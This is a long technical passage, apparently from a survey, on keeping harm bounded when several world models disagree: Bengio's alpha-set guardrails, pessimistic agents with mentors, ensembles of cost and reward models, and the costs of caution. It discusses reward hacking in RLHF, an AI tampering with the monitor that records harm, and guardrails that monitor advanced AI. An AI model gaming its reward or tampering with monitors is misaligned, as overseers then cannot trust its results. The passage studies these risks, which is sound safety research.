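For the box at location A, the product of a model's weight and its probability of harm is 0.006 for model 1, 0.007 for model 2 and 0.030 for the human's model. The guardrail therefore selects the human's model, which gives a bound of 0.60, and rejects A. At B it selects model 2 and rejects the location with a bound of 0.08. At C it selects model 1 and accepts the location with a bound of 0.01. The visitor's model predicts certain harm, but its weight is 0.001, so its product is also 0.001 and the guardrail never selects it. The human's model blocks A until its weight falls to about 1.2%, whereas the averaged constraint allows A at 6.2%.

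The theorem doesn't yet apply, although this looks like the compromise the operator wanted. If the human is right, the true harm probability at C is 0.04, and the guardrail's limit of 0.01 is too low. The guarantee begins only once the true model has the largest weight, and the operator can't tell from the theorem when that has happened.

### Data that depend on the agent's actions

A robot that learns while it acts chooses what it will observe next, so its data are not independent, and the true model's weight may never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues rely on the weaker fact that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. For example, if the human's model is true and has a prior weight of 0.05, there is at most a 10% chance that its weight will ever fall below 0.005.

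The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's weight, which does not rise on average from one observation to the next. In the delivery example, suppose the human's model is true and has a weight of 0.5, so the inverse is 2. A punctual delivery lowers the weight to 0.385 and raises the inverse to 2.6. A late delivery raises the weight to 0.714 and lowers the inverse to 1.4. Each outcome has probability 0.5, so the expected inverse is still 2.

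Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, a trader could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that level. But nobody can expect to profit from a price that never rises on average, so the chance must be at most δ.

No general result can do much better. Suppose there are two models, and the first observation is certain under the false one but has probability δ under the true one. If the true model has a small prior weight, then with probability δ this observation occurs and reduces that weight to roughly δ times its original value. Both models make the same predictions from then on, so later evidence cannot raise the weight again.

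This fact implies that the probability of harm is at most the largest product of a model's weight and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true model's prior weight. This limit is often useless. For location C, with the human's model true and δ at 0.1, it is 0.006/0.005 = 1.2, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

### The α set

A tighter limit comes from discarding light models first. Rank the models from heaviest to lightest. The model in place n belongs to the α set if

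wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

so it must hold at least a share α of the total weight down to and including itself. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already used such a set for a machine that imitates a person.

In the box example, model 1 has a share of 1, model 2 has 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37, and the human's model has 0.05. The choice of α therefore settles which locations pass:

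| α | Models in the set | Locations within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.37 | Model 1 | A, B and C |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.37 | Models 1 and 2 | A and C |
| 0.05 or less | All three | C |

The visitor's model enters only when α is 0.001 or less. An α of 0.01 therefore includes the human and excludes the visitor.

The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the prior weight of the true model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds the highest one given by any model in the set, for any action at any time. By the earlier result, the true model's weight probably stays above α throughout. That keeps the true model in the set, because the total weight is never more than 1 and so every model with a weight of at least α is included. A single δ covers the whole run, however many decisions the agent makes.

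A model can be in the set without having this guarantee. At an α of 0.05, the human's model is in the set today, but no δ below 1 satisfies the condition. α must be below 0.0025 for 95% confidence and below 0.0005 for 99%, at which point the set also includes the visitor's model. The operator therefore can't offer the human 99% confidence without restoring the visitor's veto.

The α set does correct one fault of the chance constraint. The weights determine which models are in the set before the planner compares any actions, so the planner can't drop a model because heeding its warning would reduce the reward. But the α set doesn't limit the total weight of the models it leaves out. Suppose the modellers split the model that predicts danger from the cup into ten slightly different versions, each with a weight of 0.005. An α of 0.01 excludes all ten, although their total weight is still 0.05.

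### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a type of problem called a "bandit". An agent repeatedly chooses an arm without knowing the rewards in advance. It can see which of ten features each arm has, but not which features count towards the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted models, one for each possible set of features that count, and updates the weights after every reward. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

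If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this level at roughly the mean reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail at several rejection thresholds.

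| Guardrail | Harm estimate for each arm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Harm probability in the true model | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average | Weighted average over all models | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Largest product | Harm probability in the model with the largest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as the α set with a small α |
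| α set | Highest harm probability in the set | Depends strongly on α |

Even the cheating guardrail failed often at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each step separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has about a 93% chance of an explosion.

With α close to 0, the α guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at the higher thresholds. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 many episodes ended too early for the agent to benefit. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

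This result is disappointing for a method meant to improve on averaging, but the test favours the average. The researchers drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent started with, so the agent's weights were correct. When the average gave a harm probability of 0.1, explosions followed a tenth of the time. A worst case is most useful when the weights are wrong or when a neglected model contains a serious danger, and neither was true in this experiment.

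The experiment also shows how small α must be for the theorem to apply. Each model starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires an α below about 0.0001, and the theorem gives no guarantee at moderate values of α.

In a second test, an agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no rejections or explosions, while the researchers compared the α guardrail's estimates with the true harm probabilities. For larger α, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overall figure was good because of the less dangerous arms, where underestimates matter least.

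The theory doesn't limit how far the guardrail may overestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

### Pessimistic agents and mentors

Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It adds models to its set, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a share β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. In the box example, the human's model is in the set if β is 0.95 or more.

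Choosing the set by total weight avoids excluding many light models that together carry a lot of weight. The excluded models weigh less than 1 − β in total, so a bound that holds throughout the set also satisfies a chance constraint with ε at 1 − β. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) makes a similar connection in control theory, where a safety condition that holds across a credible set of models (one with a stated share of the weight) gives a matching probability that the system never leaves its safe region.

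A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand a decision to a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights, and computes how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

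The safety theorem needs no definition of harm. For any event that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could detect, the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it goes to zero as β approaches 1, though the mentor may still cause it.

The proof pairs the true model with a twin that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Both predict the same observations until then, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. While the twin is in the set of plausible models, any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

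The theorem may require extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.05 and the twin has a thousandth of that, 95% confidence requires β to be at least 0.9999975. The guarantee also treats a harmless novelty the same as a catastrophe, and it covers only the first occurrence of each event. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal and acknowledge that it is intractable except with very simple model classes.

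A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor rather than just copying it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of ½. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's agent aims to copy a person. It keeps an α set of models of that person, and sets the probability of each action to the lowest that any model in the set gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and the agent asks the person with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the agent takes the first with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

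One experiment simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A tiny α was therefore practical here, unlike in the bandit, because the imitator could ask for help when its models disagreed. The number of requests was also far below the proven limit, which grows with 1/α³.

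Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its risk approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn reward. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. This approach assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

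In the box example, the person who knows about the water would be an excellent mentor. An engineer who believes model 1 would put the box at A, and a robot that learned from this engineer would make the same mistake.

### Later guardrails and the return of the average

Bengio's later work still proposes a guardrail, but does not always base it on the worst case over plausible models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability crosses a threshold. Bengio's organisation LawZero plans to use the system this way to monitor the most advanced AI systems.

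The formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), describes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds for releasing and for withholding both come from a single posterior, which averages over all the theories.

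This test can repeat the original failure when applied to the box. Suppose leaving the box where it is has a 1% chance of harm in every model. A threshold of 1.65 then corresponds to the bound of 0.05. Location A passes because it raises the averaged log-odds by only about 1.49, even though the rise is about 5 in the human's model alone.

Bengio and colleagues argue that when a safety-relevant statement is ambiguous, a hazardous reading in the posterior raises the estimate of harm by itself. But the increase is only proportional to that reading's weight. Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. They define a dangerous predictor by the expected harm from using it under the ideal posterior, so a hazard with little weight in that posterior also counts for little in judging whether a predictor is dangerous.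 They leave open whether the posterior adequately accounts for the relevant hazards.

### When the true model is missing

The α set's guarantee requires the prior to give the true model some weight. Bengio calls this "a sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the 2024 paper. He hopes that more computing power will bring estimates of the posterior closer to the exact one, making such guardrails safer as AI advances. But even the exact posterior gives no weight to a model that had none in the prior.

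The 2024 paper uses a simple example to show what can go wrong. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to a delivery being on time, another assigns 0.3, and the true probability is 0.5. The weight keeps shifting between the models, and each holds almost all of it infinitely often. If only the first model predicts danger at A, then for any fixed α the guardrail will alternate between blocking A and permitting it.

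The delivery example has a related problem. At an α of 0.05, seven punctual deliveries remove the human's model from the α set, the same number that removed its protection under the chance constraint. Such a run would be very unlikely if everything in the human's model were true, and the theorem accounts for that. But the human may be wrong about deliveries and right about the cup. The true model is then a combination that nobody listed, so the theorem doesn't apply.

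Adding the combination to the list works here too. The new model predicts on-time deliveries as well as models 1 and 2 do, so if it takes half of the human's starting weight, it stays in the set at any α up to about 0.3, however many deliveries arrive on time.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a harder problem, in which one theory defines harm as what really happens and another as what the monitoring system records. While the monitoring works, the two theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set. The guardrail can then block a first attempt to tamper with the monitor, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

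Separating every belief in this way requires many models and a very small α. Ten independent yes-or-no disputes produce 1,024 combinations, as many models as in the bandit. If the combinations have equal weights, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and in the bandit an α close to zero blocked almost every action. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without first explaining everything else.

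Until such bounds exist, an operator can restore the human's veto by keeping the human's model in the set by hand. Adding a model can only raise the worst case, so the theorem still holds for the other models. The operator also has to do this if the weights express people's standing, because the theorem treats the weights as probabilities.

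## Averaging over learned ensembles of cost and reward models

In much of machine learning, the candidate models are neural networks trained to predict how the world will respond to an action, how good a result is or how much harm it does. An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task. Its members usually train on the same data, but start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. They make similar predictions where examples are plentiful, but diverge where examples are scarce, because many different networks fit the data equally well and the random start determines which one training produces.

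Engineers usually weight the members equally, so each network in an ensemble of five has a weight of 0.2. If the average probability of harm is bounded by d = 0.05, the probability under one network can reach d divided by its weight, or 0.25. The weight is based only on the number of networks, not on an assessment of that network's predictions.

### Dynamics ensembles in safe reinforcement learning

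Estimating a policy's expected cost takes many trials, which are slow on a real robot and may do damage. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, therefore train an ensemble to predict the next state and let the robot practise on its predictions. A randomly chosen member makes the predictions, so the estimated cost is an equally weighted average over the ensemble. They also measure how much the members' predictions differ, and mix in more real data when they differ too much. In simulated locomotion tasks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than methods without a learned model, and kept to the cost limits about as well.

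*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* constrains the expected cost in each model rather than the average across models. It samples dynamics models and, among the policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ in every sampled model, looks for the one with the highest return in the mean model. The margin Δ is large enough that, if one sampled model is close to the truth, the policy's cost in that model differs from its true cost by at most Δ, so the true cost is at most d. The method doesn't need to identify the close model, because the constraint holds in all of them.

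The number of draws needed depends on how likely each one is to be close enough. If that chance is 1%, 299 draws give a 95% chance that at least one is. The researchers ran experiments with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a range of plausible outcomes for each state and action. They used 30 draws to match the amount of computation in an earlier method, and found that far fewer draws than the theory requires were enough to obtain safe policies. The table compares three ways of drawing the models on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Returns are averages over five runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

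| When the method draws the models | Pendulum return | Pendulum: largest excess over cost limit | Cart-pole return | Cart-pole: largest excess over cost limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Once, before learning | −190.3 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |
| Again after each episode | −195.6 | 0 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Again at every step | −185.5 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |

A version that enforced the limit only in the mean model violated that limit in both tasks. It averages the models before computing the cost, like the blended model described earlier.

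For harder tasks, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, estimated a separate cost with each, and applied the cost limit to every estimate. In five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, this version stayed within the limits throughout training and earned about as much reward as a version that used the mean of the five estimates. MBPO, an established algorithm that picks a network at random from its ensemble at every simulated step, exceeded the limits in some tasks. In a trial with a real remote-controlled race car, the mean version had higher collision costs during training than the version that limited every estimate. The safety theorem does not cover these networks, since nothing guarantees that one of the five is close to the truth.

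*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four networks to estimate an action's future cost and uses the highest, most pessimistic estimate, so one low estimate is less likely to make a dangerous action look safe.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) trains seven dynamics networks and keeps the five with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. It labels a simulated step unsafe if any of the five predicts a breach. But the held-out data contain only safe behaviour, so the test cannot show which networks predict danger best. One of the two discarded networks may be the only one that predicts a particular hazard.

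The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model. It switches to a known safe policy when the cost so far plus the pessimistic estimate of future cost would exceed the budget.

### Combining reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers, training produces more of them. The score then rises while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

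Developers can combine the scores R₁ to Rₖ of several reward models in three common ways:

- the mean, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- the minimum, which is the pessimistic choice for rewards, as the maximum is for costs
- the mean less λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice of how to combine scores with an example in which eight of ten reward models approve a suspect answer and two flag it. If the eight score it 1 and the two score it −1, the mean is 0.6, so the answer still looks good, while the minimum is −1. The variance is 0.64, so subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.28.

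All three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula:

−β ln[(e^(−R₁/β) + … + e^(−Rₖ/β)) / k].

The formula describes an adversary who moves weight towards the members with low scores but incurs a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The parameter β sets the size of the penalty. If β is very high, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a Gaussian distribution. The scores from the ten reward models are not Gaussian, and they give the following results.

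| β | Full formula | Mean less variance penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the penalised score is −2.60, although no member scores the answer below −1. The variance penalty can also lower the penalised score when one member's score is unusually high. If all five members score an answer at 1 and one then raises its score to 5, the penalised score at λ = 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.52, while the minimum stays at 1.

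Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to compare these rules for RLHF, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some tests they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. For each prompt, they generated up to 12,500 answers with the language model and selected the one with the highest combined score from the ensemble. With flipped labels, the mean led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. All three rules improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

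When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

### Errors that all the members share

Later work found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds did better than a single reward model. But some forms of reward hacking persisted because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

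Using networks from different developers does not necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, as the reward. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the average reward kept rising. The experiment did not test using the minimum of the four judgements as the reward instead.

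Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the rules by using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Using the mean led to a correct choice on 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty on 13 each, and the best single judge on 9. The one-problem difference between the mean and the two pessimistic rules is too small to show that pessimism helped. The answers also came from a weak model, so the test provides little evidence about stronger ones.

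To see why pessimism may not help, write member j's score as

Rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all members share and uⱼ is the member's own error. The mean is q + c plus the average of the uⱼ, and the minimum is q + c plus the lowest uⱼ. Both contain the whole of c. The variance depends only on the uⱼ, so a large shared error can go with perfect agreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal it, because raising c and lowering q by the same amount leaves every score unchanged.

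Adding members to an ensemble soon stops helping if they share an error. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and no number of members reduces it more than two independent ones would. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, when the reward models are unbiased, the trained language model's true reward approaches the best possible as the ensemble grows. If the reward models share a bias, training instead approaches the policy that is best for the biased average.

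This can also happen with the box. Suppose the engineers train their networks on records of rooms where no full cup stood next to wiring, and every network gives location A a harm probability of 0.01. The mean and the maximum are then both 0.01, a penalty for disagreement changes nothing, and the robot uses A.

The human's model contains the missing information, so the operator can add it to the ensemble by hand. If the robot uses the highest estimate, A is blocked however many networks there are. If it uses the mean, the result depends on how many there are. With five networks and the human's model, the average at A is 0.108, which is above the bound. With 14 networks it is 0.049, and A passes. The extra networks reduce the weight of the human's model, just as splitting model 1 into variants did earlier.

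### When the average runs over prompts

Developers of language models also limit harm on average over prompts. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then trains the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes this as a constrained reinforcement learning problem. There is only one cost model, so the expected cost is an average over prompts and answers, not over cost models.

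Averaging over models uses the same arithmetic as averaging a constraint over prompts, but the weights mean something different. A prompt's weight is how often it occurs, which developers can estimate by counting. If 5% of requests get a harmful answer, harm occurs in 5% of cases. A 5% weight on a candidate model expresses belief in that model or the standing of the person who holds it. If that model is right, harm occurs at the rate it predicts wherever the model applies, and more requests will not bring that rate down to the weighted average.

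An average over prompts can still hide harm to the people who send particular prompts. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its answers are unsafe. The bound of d divided by the weight does not apply here, because costs can be negative. If the cost were 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, a very safe answer would count the same as any other safe answer.

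Peng and colleagues replace each cost c with max(c, 0), so a safe answer contributes nothing and cannot offset an unsafe one. Their method, RePO, trains only for helpfulness on safe answers and adds a penalty for harm on unsafe ones. The penalty weight rises as violations accumulate, up to a cap. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two language models, using a cost limit of zero.

| Language model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers |
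|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below the limit, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 8.5%. These figures make both methods look safer than they are, because the cost model that judged the answers was also used in training. When GPT-4 judged answers to a different mix of prompts, it rated 68.6% of the RePO model's answers safe and 45.9% of the Safe RLHF model's. Penalising each breach separately protects rare prompts only if the cost model recognises the harm. An ensemble of cost models could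 catch a harm that one of them misses, provided another recognises it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on expected cost and add a statistical guarantee. During training, they require the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. They then test the finished model on prompts held back from training and calculate an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

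In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. This is encouraging, but a method that failed 8% of the time would still have about a one in twelve chance of passing all 30 trials. The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the data. It covers only the average cost, as the cost model measures it, so it allows safety compensation.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on expected cost with first-order stochastic dominance, a condition on the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the share of answers above that level must be no larger than in a comparison distribution. Many very safe answers cannot make up for an excess of catastrophic ones, because the condition also applies at the highest cost levels. But it still permits as large a share of catastrophic answers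 as the comparison distribution contains.

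## What the remedies cost

A requirement stricter than the averaged constraint rules out some policies that the average would allow. Either the best remaining policy earns less, or no policy remains. Both are forms of conservatism cost.

### The box under every requirement

The table gives the best return the robot can earn under each requirement, first with a single location and then with a random choice among locations. The bound is 0.05 unless the row gives another limit.

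| Requirement | Best single location | Return | Return with random choice | Harm probability in the human's model at that location |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaged constraint | A | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Averaged constraint, limit 0.0025 | none | – | – | – |
| Chance constraint, ε = 0.05 | A | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Chance constraint, ε = 0.04 | C | 6 | 7.25 | 0.04 |
| Average over the worst 10% of the weight | C | 6 | 7.25 | 0.04 |
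| Per-model constraint | C | 6 | 7.25 | 0.04 |
| Worst case, sa-rectangular set | C | 6 | 6.50 | 0.04 |
| Plausible models only, α = 0.10 | A | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Plausible models only, α = 0.05 | C | 6 | 7.25 | 0.04 |
| Averaged constraint plus a separate bound in the human's model | B | 8 | 8.07 | 0.03 |

The plain average allows A because the human's model has so little weight, and the stricter limit of 0.0025 rejects even C. The chance constraint allows A once ε reaches the weight of the human's model. When ε is 0.04, no model has a low enough weight to be ignored, so the result is the same as under the per-model constraint, which only C of the three locations meets.

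Averaging over the worst tenth of the weight also gives that result here. The rectangular set allows less mixing. The plausible set excludes the human's model at an α of 0.10 and includes it at 0.05. The last row allows B, despite its harm probability of 0.08 in model 2, because only the human has a separate bound.

Every row that selects B or C protects the human, as does the row that stops the robot. The chance constraint, the worst share and the plausible set would no longer do so if the weight given to the human fell far enough, but the per-model constraint, the rectangular set and the separate bound still would.

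Moving from A to the mixed policy worth 7.25 gives up 2.75 units of return. If the weights are correct, this lowers the chance of an accident from 0.043 to 0.026, so it gives up about 160 units for each accident avoided. If the human is right, the chance falls from 0.60 to 0.05, and the figure is 5 units. People who disagree about the models will therefore also disagree about whether the remedy gives up too much return for the accidents it prevents.

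Tightening the safety bound lowers the return and can then rule out every policy with little warning. Under the per-model constraint with random choice, the best return is 8.18 at a bound of 0.08, 7.25 at 0.05 and 6.78 at 0.037, but no policy meets the constraint at 0.036.

### Machine maintenance

Steimle's thesis measures the cost of caution using the example of a machine that wears out. The machine's running cost depends on which of six quality levels it is at. At each of six decision times, the operator can leave the machine alone, pay 5 for a minor repair or pay 8 for a major one.

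Nobody knows exactly how fast the machine deteriorates, so Steimle drew 100 models at random around a central estimate. In that estimate, an unrepaired machine has a 0.8 chance of dropping a level. Steimle used three settings for how much the models differ. The standard deviation of this chance across the models is about 0.12 at the widest setting and about 0.04 at the narrowest.

The study considers four objectives: the lowest weighted average cost, the lowest cost in the worst model, the lowest cost that holds in a chosen share of the models, and the smallest regret. It also considers the best policies for the blended model and for a rectangular set built from the 100 models. None of these has a separate safety bound, so the study measures how much money caution costs but does not count breaches.

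Regret in a model is the best return any policy could earn there minus the chosen policy's return. A planner who minimises the largest regret avoids doing much worse than necessary in any model, and does not give extra attention to a model just because every policy does badly in it.

Low regret doesn't guarantee safety, however. If an accident with the box reduces reward by 50 units, the largest regret is 26.5 at A, 5 at B and 4 at C, so the planner chooses C. If an accident reduces reward by 20 units, the figures are 9.4, 3.2 and 4, and the planner chooses B, which breaks the bound in model 2.

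At the widest setting, the policies for the machine compared as follows.

| Policy | Cost in its worst model | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest weighted average cost | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| Lowest cost in the worst model | 26.9 | 6.1 |
| Best for the rectangular set | 28.9 | 9.7 |

Planning for the worst model cut the highest cost by about 8%. The resulting policy also cost less than the weighted-average policy at the 18th percentile, counting from the costliest models, but it cost more over the rest of the distribution, which includes most of the models.

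The rectangular policy had the largest regret of the three and almost no advantage in the worst case. It repaired machines in poor condition less often. Steimle suggests that it may be designed for deterioration so rapid that repairs are not worth their cost. Comparing policies by their worst case in the rectangular set is also misleading. By that measure, the policy with the lowest real worst-case cost looked 3.6% worse than the rectangular policy.

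When the models were most alike, the blended, weighted-average and worst-case policies were identical, so guarding against the worst model did not reduce average performance. A related experiment in the thesis used 10 models at a time and let them differ much more. Each row of the table gives averages over 20 problems.

| Standard deviation of the chance of dropping a level | Saving from planning with separate models instead of the blend | Further saving from knowing which model is right |
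|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.33 | 3.69% | 19.55% |
| 0.28 | 2.15% | 17.43% |
| 0.12 | 0.03% | 4.56% |
| 0.09 | less than 0.01% | 2.34% |

Even when the models disagreed most, careful planning saved far less than knowing the right model would have. Better evidence may therefore be worth more than a better way of combining the models.

The stricter objectives also needed more computing. At the widest setting with 100 models, Steimle's solver had five minutes for each objective. The gap between its best solution and the proven limit was 2.4% for the weighted average, 6.2% for the percentile, 10.6% for the worst case and 50.7% for regret. The policy comparison above therefore measures the regret of the other policies but does not include a policy that minimises regret.

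In the later article on decomposition methods, Steimle compared all four objectives on 30 smaller problems, with 20 models each. As the models became more alike, the optimal weighted-average, percentile and worst-case costs converged, and the largest regret fell. Denton likewise concludes in *Optimization of Markov Decision Processes with Model Ambiguity* that the form of protection matters less when the models vary less.

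These results come from one kind of deteriorating machine, and the tests used the same models as the planning. Steimle also drew the transition probabilities for each state and action independently, so the study doesn't show what happens when one hidden cause affects many of those probabilities.

### Blood pressure and cholesterol treatment

The medical study discussed earlier, which uses two risk calculators, gives results for each model separately. The table shows Steimle's figures for quality-adjusted life years gained per 1,000 patients, compared with never starting treatment.

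| Patients and policy | Gain in the heart associations' model | Gain in the Framingham model | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men, best for the heart associations' model | 695.9 | 1,788.9 | 91.6 |
| Men, best for the Framingham model | 561.5 | 1,880.5 | 134.4 |
| Men, compromise | 679.3 | 1,841.4 | 39.1 |
| Women, best for the heart associations' model | 205.2 | 1,401.1 | 269.3 |
| Women, best for the Framingham model | −155.3 | 1,670.4 | 360.5 |
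| Women, compromise | 147.9 | 1,464.1 | 206.3 |

For men, the compromise loses about 2% of the best possible gain in each model. For women, it loses 28% in the heart associations' model and 12% in the Framingham model. Disagreement between the calculators therefore reduces the achievable gain much more for women, even when the planner takes both into account.

A rule that treatment must be no worse than no treatment in every model would exclude the Framingham policy for women. The rule would not lower the best available weighted gain here, because the compromise policy satisfies it and has the highest weighted gain of the three policies.

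Worst-case planning would give women the Framingham policy, which this rule excludes. Under that policy, a woman's expected total of quality-adjusted years is lower in the Framingham model than in the heart associations' model, so the Framingham total is the worst case. No other policy can raise that total, so the harm that the Framingham policy does in the heart associations' model doesn't affect the choice.

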